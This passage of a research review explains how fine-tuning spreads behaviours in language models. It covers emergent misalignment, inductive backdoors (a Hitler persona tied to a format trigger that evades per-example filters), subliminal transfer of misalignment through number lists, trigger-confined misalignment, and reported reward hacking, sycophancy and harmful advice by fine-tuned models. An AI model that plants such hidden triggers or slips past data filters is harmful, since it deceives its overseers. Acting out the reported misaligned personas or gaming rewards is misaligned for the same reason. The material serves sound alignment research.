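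According to Zhang and colleagues, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compared the narrow and general solutions on efficiency and stability, and the general solution did better on both. A more efficient solution fits the data with a smaller change to the weights, which can be measured by the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Turner and colleagues had found that the narrow solution needed a larger norm to reach the same performance on malicious medical advice. A more stable solution holds up better when something disturbs the weights.

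An invented example shows why a narrow solution might need a larger change. Suppose that a change of norm 3 makes the model reckless on every subject. To limit this to money, the model also has to detect the subject and cancel the recklessness elsewhere, which might take a change of norm 4 in other weights, for a total norm of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Training starts from the original weights and usually lasts a few hundred steps, so it will probably reach the smaller change first. The loss on the financial examples is then already low, so training on them no longer pushes the model towards the larger change.

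Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning rate during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with five kinds of schedule, some of which repeatedly raised the rate to push the model out of one solution and perhaps into another. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better alignment scores than the other. The alignment gaps in these pairs reached 17 points out of 100 on the original 24 test questions but shrank to between 1 and 4 points on sets of 200 or more, so the large gaps were probably noise. They found no sign that a trainer could easily reach the narrow solution by chance, though they tested only one model and one dataset, and the schedules may all have led to the same solution.

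The general solution has a smaller norm, but that doesn't fully explain why the model learns it. Something about the pretrained model must make becoming "reckless" a smaller change than becoming "reckless about money", and experiments with harmless data give some idea of what that might be.

### Old bird names and Israeli dishes

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the user asked for a species of bird and the reply gave a nineteenth-century name that is no longer used. The model then often behaved as if it were living in that century. It named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said there were 38 US states.

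Other datasets had similar effects. Training the model to use the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia made it act as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Training it to name Israeli foods whenever someone asked for a dish made its answers to political questions more favourable to Israel. After this training, the researchers found more activity in the model's components related to Israel in general, but not in those related to Israeli food.

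Training on individually harmless facts can also give a model a harmful persona. Betley, Cocola and colleagues wrote 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, none of which identified him on its own. The trained model took on the persona of Hitler and became broadly misaligned. In another version, the researchers gave these examples a distinctive format and mixed them with ordinary, well-behaved replies, which made up 97% of the data. The model then behaved like Hitler only when a prompt used that format. A filter that checks examples one at a time would not have flagged either dataset.

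A model can even acquire the opposite of the values in its fine-tuning data. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the benevolent goals of the robot in *Terminator 2*. When a prompt placed the model in 1984, the year the first film is set, the model adopted the malevolent goals of that film's robot, although no fine-tuning example had mentioned the year or those goals. The model must have drawn the connection from what it learned about the films in pretraining.

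Betley, Cocola and colleagues ran all their experiments on GPT-4.1 and repeated some on models with public weights. They picked the examples to demonstrate the effect, so the results don't show how often an ordinary narrow dataset would have it. The researchers also say they have no general theory for predicting it.

### From economics to criminal justice

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested datasets that a business might plausibly use. They first took 200 questions about economics and wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers in dry academic prose. They trained GPT-4.1 on each version, then had a judge model score the political lean of its replies on ten other themes, including criminal justice and the environment. They also tried answers to practical business questions, and personnel advice (on hiring and performance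 reviews, for example) that tended to explain individual problems in structural terms.

| Training data | Examples | Average shift on other subjects (negative is rightward) |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 |
| Right-leaning business and finance | 62 | −0.14 |
| Left-leaning business and finance | 62 | +0.13 |
| Personnel advice | 50 | +0.15 |

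The economics models also shifted slightly on everyday matters such as holidays and food, but hardly at all on questions with no political association, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. Rewriting the economics answers in the usual tone of a chat assistant, without changing their content, weakened the effect. The shift also appeared when the models chose between fixed options, so the judge's bias can't be the whole explanation. On an established survey of political opinions, the changes were small. The score was +0.05 before training, +0.01 for the right-leaning model and +0.07 for the left-leaning one. An open-weight Gemma model shifted in the same directions but by less.

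Graham and colleagues interpret this as the model inferring an ideological identity from the data. Some of their results fit that interpretation poorly. On 85 prompts that probe for hard-left views, the original model scored 0.11 for extremity, the left-leaning economics model 0.37, and the right-leaning model 0.31. The right-leaning model scored slightly lower, 0.28, on the corresponding hard-right prompts. A model with a right-wing identity should not score higher on hard-left prompts than on hard-right ones. Many of these prompts push for an extreme answer, so training may also have made the models more willing to go along with the user's suggestions.

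The right-leaning models also became more likely to turn right at a fork in the road and to prefer starboard to port. Graham and colleagues suspect that this effect is shallow, since the models showed no similar shift between east and west. It looks more like an association between words than a character trait.

The researchers compared fine-tuning with showing the original model five of the training examples in its system prompt. On new economics questions, the examples in the prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other subjects, they usually moved the model in the same direction as fine-tuning, but by much less. A trainer can therefore put a few examples in a prompt for a quick preview of how a dataset might change a model, but seeing no change is only weak evidence that fine-tuning won't cause one.

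Another of their datasets resembles the help-desk example. It has 50 pieces of sales advice on food supplements, all with research support. Each piece emphasises whatever favours the product and ends by urging the customer to buy. After training on it, the model's score for pushing back against users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.59. If the shop's best agent is also its best salesperson, training on her replies might make the model agreeable when it ought to object.

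Graham and colleagues also rewrote accurate food-safety answers in the style of a wellness magazine and trained a model on them. On a scale from scientific to "credulous/wellness-coded", the trained model scored 0.49 higher on health questions and 0.27 higher on control questions. Some of the rise probably comes from style, because the scale measures wellness-magazine style as well as false beliefs. The model's resistance to delusions also fell to 0.58, which is better evidence that training changed what it will endorse.

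*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports that training models on liberal and conservative conversations caused ideological shifts that weakened as the test questions moved further in meaning from the training data. The shifts still affected a practical task that measured gender bias. In a second experiment, training on documents written like pretraining text, about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis, changed the attitudes models expressed on direct questions, but not their behaviour on practical tasks or loosely related questions. Training a model on conversations in which the assistant states an opinion may therefore affect its behaviour more than training it on documents about the subject.

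### The character who would have written the data

Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain the bird experiment with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after seeing some data D. Applied to personas, it is

P(persona | D) ∝ P(D | persona) × P(persona)

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, the probability that this persona would produce the data. The second is the prior, the probability of the persona before fine-tuning.

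Suppose a modern assistant would answer with an archaic bird name 1% of the time, and a nineteenth-century speaker would do so 50% of the time. Each example with an archaic name multiplies the odds in favour of the nineteenth-century speaker by 50. Ten such examples multiply them by about 10¹⁷, which makes the modern assistant a very implausible explanation of the data.

A third candidate is a speaker who names birds as a nineteenth-century person would but is otherwise modern. This candidate predicts the training data just as well as the thoroughly old-fashioned speaker, so no number of bird examples changes the odds between them. If the old-fashioned speaker was 1,000 times as probable before fine-tuning, it will still be 1,000 times as probable after all 208 examples. Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest that the old-fashioned speaker was far more probable before fine-tuning, because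 pretraining includes many texts by people from the nineteenth century and presumably none by modern people who write like them only about birds. This would also help explain why the general solution requires a smaller change to the weights.

By the same reasoning, a few present-day answers about inventions should quickly raise the odds of the speaker who is old-fashioned only about birds, but replies that both speakers would give should not change the odds. That may be why Graham and colleagues' left-leaning economics model kept about half of its shift after they mixed in an equal number of general replies, since a left-leaning assistant and a neutral one would help with most requests in the same way.

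In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic develop this idea into a broader account of chat models. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. They predict a training example's effect by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt, because they expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. On this view, insecure code is evidence of malice if nobody requested it but of ordinary helpfulness if somebody did, which fits the result of the educational control.

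The account also covers training without any example replies. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so. If the model's replies depend on what it has learned about a character, descriptions of the character should affect them as example replies do.

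The account can fit almost any result after the fact. If bad car advice had made a model careless only about cars, one could say that it had learned the character of an incompetent mechanic. Marks and colleagues discuss cases that seem to conflict with their view, such as a Claude model that reasons correctly that 3 + 5 = 8, then tells the user this is incorrect and immediately contradicts itself. They attribute this to the underlying model simulating the Assistant badly. That explanation may well be right, but it makes the account harder to refute. They say they don't know how complete the account is.

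### Persona features inside the model

Measurements inside models provide a more independent test. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's activations into a few components chosen from a very large set. Each component, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the activations, and researchers try to work out its meaning from the texts in which it is most active. They trained the autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, so its features probably existed before the fine-tuning.

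Wang and colleagues measured how active each of 2.1 million features was on the 44 test prompts before and after training on bad advice, and selected 1,000 candidates based on the increase. They then steered the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model wrote. Ten features could make the original GPT-4o misaligned and, with the sign reversed, make misaligned models behave better. They named the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. As Marks and colleagues note, it is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. The written reasoning of the models that Wang and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning sometimes mentioned such a character, for example a "bad boy" persona.

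*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Training on harmful data strengthened features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas. Steering previously well-behaved models with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for those most closely connected with these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

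These results show that directions learned in pretraining can turn misalignment on and off, as the persona account predicts. They don't quite show that the model selects a character. The OpenAI team chose its ten features because they changed misalignment the most, and named them afterwards by reading examples. A direction that represents hostile or sarcastic text in general might pass the same tests.

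Fine-tuning also weakens some features. Vetter and colleagues found less activity in features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that strengthening some of the weakened features made misaligned models behave well again, but suppressing many of them one at a time in the original model did little to make it misaligned. Losing part of the assistant's character therefore seems to contribute to misalignment, though the loss of a single feature does not seem to be enough to cause it.

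### Why are the effects so uneven?

Even strongly misaligned models answer most questions acceptably, which suggests that fine-tuning does not simply replace one character with another. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, average harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100 depending on the question. They investigated three possible sources of this variation: how well the model had learned the training data, what the model was like before fine-tuning, and how closely the test prompts resembled the training prompts.

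Across several models and datasets, misalignment mostly increased as the training loss fell. Among runs that differed only in learning schedule, the correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84 on 320 questions about harmful subjects. So if training on bad medical advice causes more misalignment than training on insecure code, the model may just have learned the medical advice more thoroughly.

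The pretrained model's behaviour explains a little of the unevenness across questions. The fine-tuned chat model tended to give more harmful answers on the same questions as the pretrained model, but the average correlation was only about 0.3, or roughly 9% of the variation. Zhang and colleagues could predict more, between 20% and 50% of the variation in later scores, using only the model's activations on each question before the harmful fine-tuning. The rest must depend partly on the dataset, because different datasets misaligned the same model on different questions.

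The third comparison was of the changes that fine-tuning made to the model's activations at the end of each prompt. These changes were broadly similar on test and training prompts, and more similar when the model had represented the two kinds of prompt similarly before fine-tuning. In the middle of the network, this earlier similarity accounted for an average of 84% of the variation in how similar the changes were, compared with about 3% for a control using random directions. In the final layer, it accounted for only 26%.

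This is close to what Ren's formula predicts for prompts that depend on the same weights. It also fits the finding that models trained on code gave more misaligned answers when questions were in a code format. This account is compatible with the persona account, since it concerns where a behaviour will appear and the persona account concerns what kind of behaviour the model learns.

The overlap results come from three combinations of model and data, all with Qwen models, and measure how activations changed rather than whether the answers became harmful. Nobody could yet use them to predict which of the shop's customers' questions a flawed dataset would affect.

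### Preferences passed on through numbers

In all the examples so far, a person who knew the result could find some connection between the training data and the new behaviour. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, removed that connection. They instructed a model, the teacher, to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter kept only replies containing nothing but numbers and punctuation. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these lists without the instruction about owls. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Lists from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

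The researchers call this subliminal learning. It also happened when the training data was short computer programs and when the trait was misalignment. In one test, a GPT-4.1 teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code wrote lists of numbers. The researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a student on the rest. The student gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls. The test questions asked for answers in a list format similar to the training data, which probably increased the rate. In another test, the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. The student's rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

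The preference normally passed only between copies of the same model. This suggests that the numbers contained no hidden meaning, because other models should have been able to learn from it too. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights. Putting the lists in the student's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them had no effect, so the preview that Graham and colleagues recommend would have missed the problem.

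Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why the starting weights matter. The idea is easiest to follow if the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, on any inputs at all. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and the student's first step of size η is

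student's step ≈ η JᵀJΔ

To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, take its inner product with Δ:

Δ · (student's step) ≈ η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and unless JΔ is zero, the student moves at least partly towards that change. If Δ came from a training step that increased the teacher's preference for owls, the student's step will tend to increase its own preference for owls, even if the inputs are all about numbers. This requires the teacher and student to have the same J, which they do only if they start from the same weights.

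The theorem covers one very small training step. In the experiments, the students took many steps and learned from filtered samples rather than from the teacher's full outputs. The owl teacher also had a system prompt instead of changed weights, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. The researchers found that preferences for some animals didn't transfer in the open-weight models they tried, and they don't know why.

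The persona account doesn't explain these results well, even if the lists are more probable from an owl-loving character. Only a closely related model responds to the lists, and knowing about owls or people who like them wouldn't help anyone recognise them. Subliminal learning may also have contributed when Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by fine-tuning it on numbers that another copy of GPT-4o had written under an instruction to be evil. They point out that the data often included numbers such as 666, which seems to be a simpler explanation, but those numbers may not have been the only cause because the teacher and student were the same model.

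The shop runs this risk if it has a model write the 500 help-desk replies instead of using its agent's. If that model has an unwanted trait and shares its starting weights with the model the shop is training, the trait could pass to the shop's model even if every reply is accurate and polite. Using a teacher model from an unrelated family should prevent this, but the shop's model might then pick up the teacher's way of working through problems and become worse at calculating refunds.

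## When does a behaviour stay under the prompt it was trained with?

Developers often train a behaviour under one system prompt and expect it to appear only there. The behaviour is more likely to stay under that prompt if the model treats the prompt as unusual or if the prompt contains an instruction to produce the behaviour. It is more likely to spread if the prompt resembles the model's default. These patterns have many exceptions, and the competing explanations for them lead to similar predictions.

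### Goblins in ChatGPT

ChatGPT used to offer a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt described a playful and enthusiastic mentor. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company trained this personality with a reward for suitably nerdy replies. It later compared replies to the same tasks and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward unintentionally tended to favour those containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

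A behaviour can be much more common under the prompt it was trained with and still spread beyond it. ChatGPT's Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of its replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so an average Nerdy reply had about 78 times as many mentions as an average reply under the other settings. Although the reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, OpenAI found when it tracked the habit during training that mentions without the prompt had risen by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it.

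These findings are compatible. Suppose mentions rise from 1% to 10% of replies under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% elsewhere. Both rates have grown tenfold, and so has narrowness, the difference between them, from about 1 percentage point to about 10. Someone who looked only at narrowness would conclude that the habit was becoming more local.

The habit began in reinforcement learning, though supervised fine-tuning may have reinforced it later. OpenAI reuses some of its models' replies as fine-tuning data, and it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5. If those examples had other system prompts, the model learned the habit directly in new contexts, without any need for transfer. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI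 found the cause, removed the reward and filtered its data. OpenAI therefore gave its coding tool Codex an instruction, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, to avoid goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

OpenAI's post mostly gives relative increases and does not describe an otherwise identical model trained without the reward. The habit was probably still rare in ordinary use. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that about an hour of informal testing produced no goblins in simple single-turn chats.

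### The persona hierarchy model

Zhao and colleagues studied the same question in a more controlled way, using supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly in mathematics, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and reward hacking. For each model and behaviour, they trained a separate LoRA adapter under each of 15 system prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. One prompt was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. Others asked the model to be a secretary, an angel, or the echo of an extinct society.

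How far the behaviour spread to other prompts varied widely. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of replies under that prompt and 50.5% under others. In another experiment, which used three distinctive prompts, the average rates were 63.8% under the training prompt and 0.4% under others.

To explain the difference, Zhao and colleagues propose a persona hierarchy model, in which a chat model has a default persona that influences its replies under every prompt and local personas that appear only under particular prompts. In their account, fine-tuning changes the default persona if the training prompt brings out something close to it, and the behaviour then spreads to other prompts. If the prompt brings out a very different persona, fine-tuning mostly changes that local one. The persona hierarchy model concerns how far a behaviour spreads, whereas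 the persona selection account concerns which character the training data suggest.

Qwen3-4B accepted all harmful requests after being trained to do so without a system prompt. With a system prompt to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2%, compared with 0% for the original model. With a prompt to accept everything, the original model accepted only 76.1%. The default behaviour seems to persist under contrary instructions, though a model with 4 billion parameters may also just be bad at following system prompts.

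### Distance from the default

To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt moves the model from its default persona. They computed a persona vector for each prompt by placing it before each of 10,000 passages of web text and averaging the model's activations at the last input token. Because the passages vary while the prompt stays the same, the average mostly reflects the prompt. They computed the default persona vector the same way, but with no added system message.

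The distance between a prompt s and the default is then

d(s) = average over layers ℓ of [1 − cos(μ_ℓ(s), μ_ℓ(default))]

where μ_ℓ(s) is the persona vector at layer ℓ. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the distance is then zero. For the Nerdy sentence the distance was 0.0221, equivalent to an angle of about 12 degrees. The researchers used middle layers, 11 to 19 of 36 in Qwen and 6 to 14 of 32 in Llama, because early layers mostly reflect a prompt's wording and late ones the choice of the next word.

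They measured every distance before fine-tuning and compared it with the narrowness of the behaviour afterwards. Greater distance went with greater narrowness. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. (The paper's abstract says that narrowness increases with *similarity* to the default, which is the reverse of what the researchers measured.)

These correlations account for roughly half of the variation in narrowness for Qwen and a third for Llama. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to extreme values, were lower (0.60 for Qwen and 0.47 for Llama), so a few very unusual prompts may produce part of the relationship. The correlation also varied between behaviours, but these differences could easily be noise, because with 15 prompts a correlation of 0.72 for a single behaviour would have a 95% interval from about 0.33 to 0.90.

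Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to rank training prompts by how narrow the result is likely to be. It can't be used to predict what share of the help desk's other replies will become warm. They studied only fixed system prompts, in two fairly small models. Nobody knows whether the same relationship holds when the context comes from earlier turns of a conversation or from a document the user has pasted in.

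### Which tokens carry the behaviour?

Zhao and colleagues also used activation patching to find where in the input the fine-tuned models' changes had their effect. They ran a fine-tuned model but replaced its activations at one layer, for a few tokens, with those of the original model. If this makes the behaviour less common, the changes at those tokens must have been contributing to it. They patched either the system prompt, together with the marker that opens the user's turn, or the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is the same in every conversation.

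Patching the system prompt greatly reduced goblin mentions in models that made them only under their training prompt, while patching the assistant marker did little. The model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" showed the opposite pattern. For reward hacking, the assistant marker mattered more in most models, but the system prompt mattered more as the behaviour became narrower. In the helpful-assistant model, patching the marker at a single layer reduced reward hacking from 72% to 46%.

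The patching results help show where fine-tuning makes its changes. Even for a behaviour that depends on the system prompt, fine-tuning could have left the activations at the system prompt's tokens unchanged and altered only how later tokens use them. Something like this happened in the earlier experiment with Gemma, where adding a vector at the last token was enough to make the model respond to a trigger. The patching results are weaker evidence about personas, because a system prompt that describes no character occupies the same token positions.

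### Earlier training changes what spreads later

Companies usually fine-tune a model several times, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether one round of training affects how far behaviour taught in the next round spreads to other prompts. They first trained a model with no system prompt, then again under a different prompt. The table below shows the results when both rounds taught the same behaviour. Each cell gives the behaviour's rate under the second round's prompt, then its average rate under other prompts.

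| Training | Mentioning goblins | Agreeing with wrong answers | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round only | 40.2%, 46.4% | 60.5%, 52.3% | 74.2%, 64.5% |
| Second round only | 63.8%, 0.4% | 67.1%, 46.1% | 78.0%, 27.0% |
| Both rounds | 72.8%, 68.0% | 77.5%, 70.8% | 76.8%, 71.0% |

Narrowness for goblins fell from about 63 points to 5. Much of that fall is unsurprising, because the first round alone had taught the model to mention goblins under other prompts. More interestingly, the second round raised mentions under those prompts by 21.6 points, from 46.4% to 68.0%, although the same training had produced almost none there in a fresh model. The evidence from reward hacking is less clear, because the second round added only 6.5 points under other prompts but had produced 27.0% there on its own.

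Narrowness also fell when the two rounds taught different behaviours. After a first round of training on goblins, agreeing with wrong answers had a narrowness of 7.4 points instead of 20.7. The first round had also moved the second round's prompts closer to the default, as the hypothesis predicts.

In a more direct test, the researchers moved a prompt closer to the default. They had the model continue 8,000 web texts without a system prompt, then trained it to produce the same continuations under the Nerdy sentence. They then trained one of the behaviours under that sentence and measured its narrowness. For comparison, they trained the model to respond to the Nerdy sentence as it would to another persona's prompt. In a second comparison, they trained it to respond to an unrelated prompt, Echo, as it would to another called Amnesiac.

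| First round | Distance from default | Goblins | Agreeing | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Nerdy to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Nerdy to Amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Nerdy to Angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Nerdy to Competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo to Amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

The prompt that moved closest to the default had the lowest narrowness for all three behaviours. This is better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the distance themselves. But the Echo round left the distance almost unchanged and still reduced the narrowness of agreeing by 9.1 points, nearly half the largest reduction for that behaviour. It also raised the narrowness of reward hacking by 7.5 points. Extra training alone can evidently shift narrowness by this much.

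Mentions of goblins stayed highly local even when the prompt was almost identical to the default by this measure. At the same distance of 0.0014, narrowness was 51.3 points for goblins and about zero for reward hacking, so locality must depend heavily on the behaviour itself.

Another, simpler reading of this experiment is that the model learned to ignore the Nerdy sentence when it learned to respond the same way with or without it. Anything it then learned with the sentence present would also appear without it. The rules with flags collapsed in a similar way when the training data gave the model no reason to use the flag.

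### Is the default persona special?

A prompt that is far from the default may also be far from the other test prompts. Ren's formula predicts more transfer between prompts that depend on the same weights, whether or not the model has a default persona. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether a training prompt's distance from the default predicts narrowness better than its average distance from the test prompts does.

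Research on fine-tuning with fiction suggests that similarity matters even without a special default. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned the chat model Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people asking for help. Half of the stories had a helpful character and half had a dismissive one. In half of the stories of each kind, the character was told not to do something, and the helpful character then started talking about bees, while the dismissive one talked about crows. The paper also trained models with the bees and crows swapped.

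After training, the model showed the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of triggered conversations in ordinary chats, and the dismissive character's quirk in about 10%. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, the dismissive character's quirk became the more common one. The model had learned both quirks, and which one appeared depended on the persona it was using.

The effect was also gradual. In another set of stories, one character was sarcastic, ended replies in French and answered in lists. With each of these features the researchers added to the system prompt, the model usually used that character's quirk more often and the ordinary helper's quirk less often.

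Much the same pattern appeared in a pretrained model without chat training, where example dialogues set the persona. Such a model has at most a weak assistant persona by default, so the result fits an explanation based on similarity between characters better than one based on a hierarchy with the assistant at the top. The comparison with Zhao and colleagues is indirect because the model learned from stories instead of from replies under a system prompt.

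Second-hand figures for goblin mentions under different ChatGPT personalities support the same conclusion. The newsletter Learn AI Repeat reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, and fell under the efficient and professional personalities. If these numbers are right, the habit spread most to the personalities most like Nerdy. The numbers are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt, though OpenAI was describing changes during training rather than between released models.

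### Triggers that describe no persona

If only personas mattered, a meaningless trigger should do little to confine a behaviour. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on 6,000 conversations with risky financial advice, using one of four triggers as the system prompt, then asked general questions unrelated to finance. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained models only on harmful advice in which each user message ended with an instruction to reply between a start tag and an end tag, and each reply did so. Both tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

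| Experiment | Trigger | Misaligned answers with trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, finance | Random code | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| Zhao, finance | String of digits | 57.1% | 48.8% |
| Zhao, finance | A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% |
| Zhao, finance | "You are a homunculus…" | 67.0% | 27.7% |
| Saxena, finance | Reply in tags | 21.25% | 13.75% |
| Saxena, sports | Reply in tags | 8.75% | 1.25% |
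| Saxena, medicine | Reply in tags | 13.0% | 0.2% |

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the random code and the digits hardly confined the misalignment, and the one trigger that described a character confined it best. The persona hierarchy model would predict this. Saxena's tags also don't describe a character, but they confined the misalignment from medical advice almost completely. The same happened in a Qwen model (22.8% with the trigger and 0.0% without) and a Gemma model (12.2% and 1.0%).

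The subject of the advice seems to matter more than the trigger. Saxena suggests that financial ideas such as risk and return are harder to isolate because they run through general knowledge, but medicine comes up in everyday conversation at least as often. Perhaps the financial data just had a stronger effect. Mukherjee and colleagues found that models that gave more unsafe replies in their training subject generally gave more in other subjects too, and something similar could apply across prompts. The financial result for Llama is also imprecise. All of Saxena's rates for finance and sports are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests each rate is based on 80 replies, not the 400 described in the method. With so few replies, the difference between 21.25% and 13.75% could be chance.

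Saxena's medical data contained 1,247 harmful examples and no examples of good advice without the tags. Adding good medical advice made little difference. In the flag experiments, by contrast, training on examples with one flag value usually made the behaviour appear with the other value too. The tags may have confined the behaviour more effectively because leaving them out changes the request more than switching a 0 to a 1 does.

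The replies also had an unusual opening, which could itself have prompted the harmful behaviour, much as a stock refusal leads to a cautious reply. Rewording the tag instruction reduced a Qwen model's misaligned answers from 21.8% to 10% or 11%. Saxena takes the remaining misalignment as evidence that the model had learned the trigger's meaning, but the model might instead have written the start tag and continued as it had in training.

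### Irrelevant prompts in other experiments

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) reports the broadest independent check of whether an arbitrary prompt can confine a behaviour. Riché and Warncke repeated seven experiments from earlier papers, mostly with Qwen models, and added fixed prompts unrelated to the trained behaviour. One stated a fact about Venus, and another introduced a perfume designer in New York.

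Training a model under an irrelevant prompt, on about 10,000 replies that were both French and playful, partly or completely suppressed some of these traits in tests without the prompt. In the experiments on bad medical advice and insecure code, one such prompt reduced emergent misalignment. Even a change between two ordinary prompts had an effect. When tested under "You are a helpful assistant", models trained on insecure code gave fewer misaligned answers if they had been trained under Qwen's standard system prompt than if they had been trained under the test prompt. The two prompts suggest nearly the same persona, so something other than persona must be responsible, such as the exact wording.

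But the result reversed in one experiment, in which Riché and Warncke trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in Spanish and capital letters. Both traits spread more to ordinary chat when training included an irrelevant prompt than when it didn't. They don't have an explanation for this. The experiment based on short programming tasks was inconclusive. Every result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences between experiments may be random.

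Riché and Warncke also report that a behaviour can become tied to the markers around a system prompt even when the text between them varies, which complicates the comparison of system prompts. Qwen3-4B has no system section by default, so some of the distance that Zhao and colleagues measured for that model may come from these markers and not from any persona.

### When the prompt asks for the behaviour

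A prompt can also keep a behaviour local by making it unnecessary to learn. In inoculation prompting, the trainer asks for an unwanted trait in the training prompt, then leaves the request out when people use the model. According to researchers at Anthropic, this works because a model that already shows the trait when asked is under less pressure to learn it. They found that changes to the training prompt that were unrelated to the trait had a much smaller effect.

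This fits the earlier point that a token has little effect in training if the model already predicts it. If the shop's system prompt says to refer medicine questions to a pharmacist, the model can predict the referrals in the training data by following that instruction, so it may learn little from them. It may then refer customers perfectly under this prompt but advise on doses when the instruction is missing.

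*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* offers some evidence that models learn less misalignment when the training prompt requests the bad trait. In three models with 6.9 billion parameters, a strong request reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3%. Requests for the trait reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did, and some of the reduction remained even when the test prompt included the request. If training had only made the misalignment depend on the prompt's absence, restoring the prompt should have brought all of it back.

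This may also explain part of the correlation between distance and narrowness. Zhao and colleagues asked for short reasoning in one prompt and for code that passes only the visible test in another. Such prompts may be far from the default and also leave the model less to learn. Measuring how often the original model shows each behaviour under each training prompt would help separate the two effects.

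## Do the objective, the learning rate and the layers trained change how far a behaviour spreads?

The objective, the learning rate and the layers trained can all change how far a behaviour spreads, even when the examples and prompts stay the same. The choice of objective affects whether a conditional rule survives, and training only the last few layers can keep unsafe advice closer to the subject of the training examples. A low learning rate can preserve a rule that the model already follows, but it limits the spread of a new behaviour mostly because the model learns less of it.

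### Imitation, self-distillation and reinforcement learning

Training a model to imitate another writer's replies uses off-policy data. In self-distillation, the model generates the replies, and SFT then makes them more likely. Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own replies, but it gives each one a reward and makes those with higher rewards more likely.

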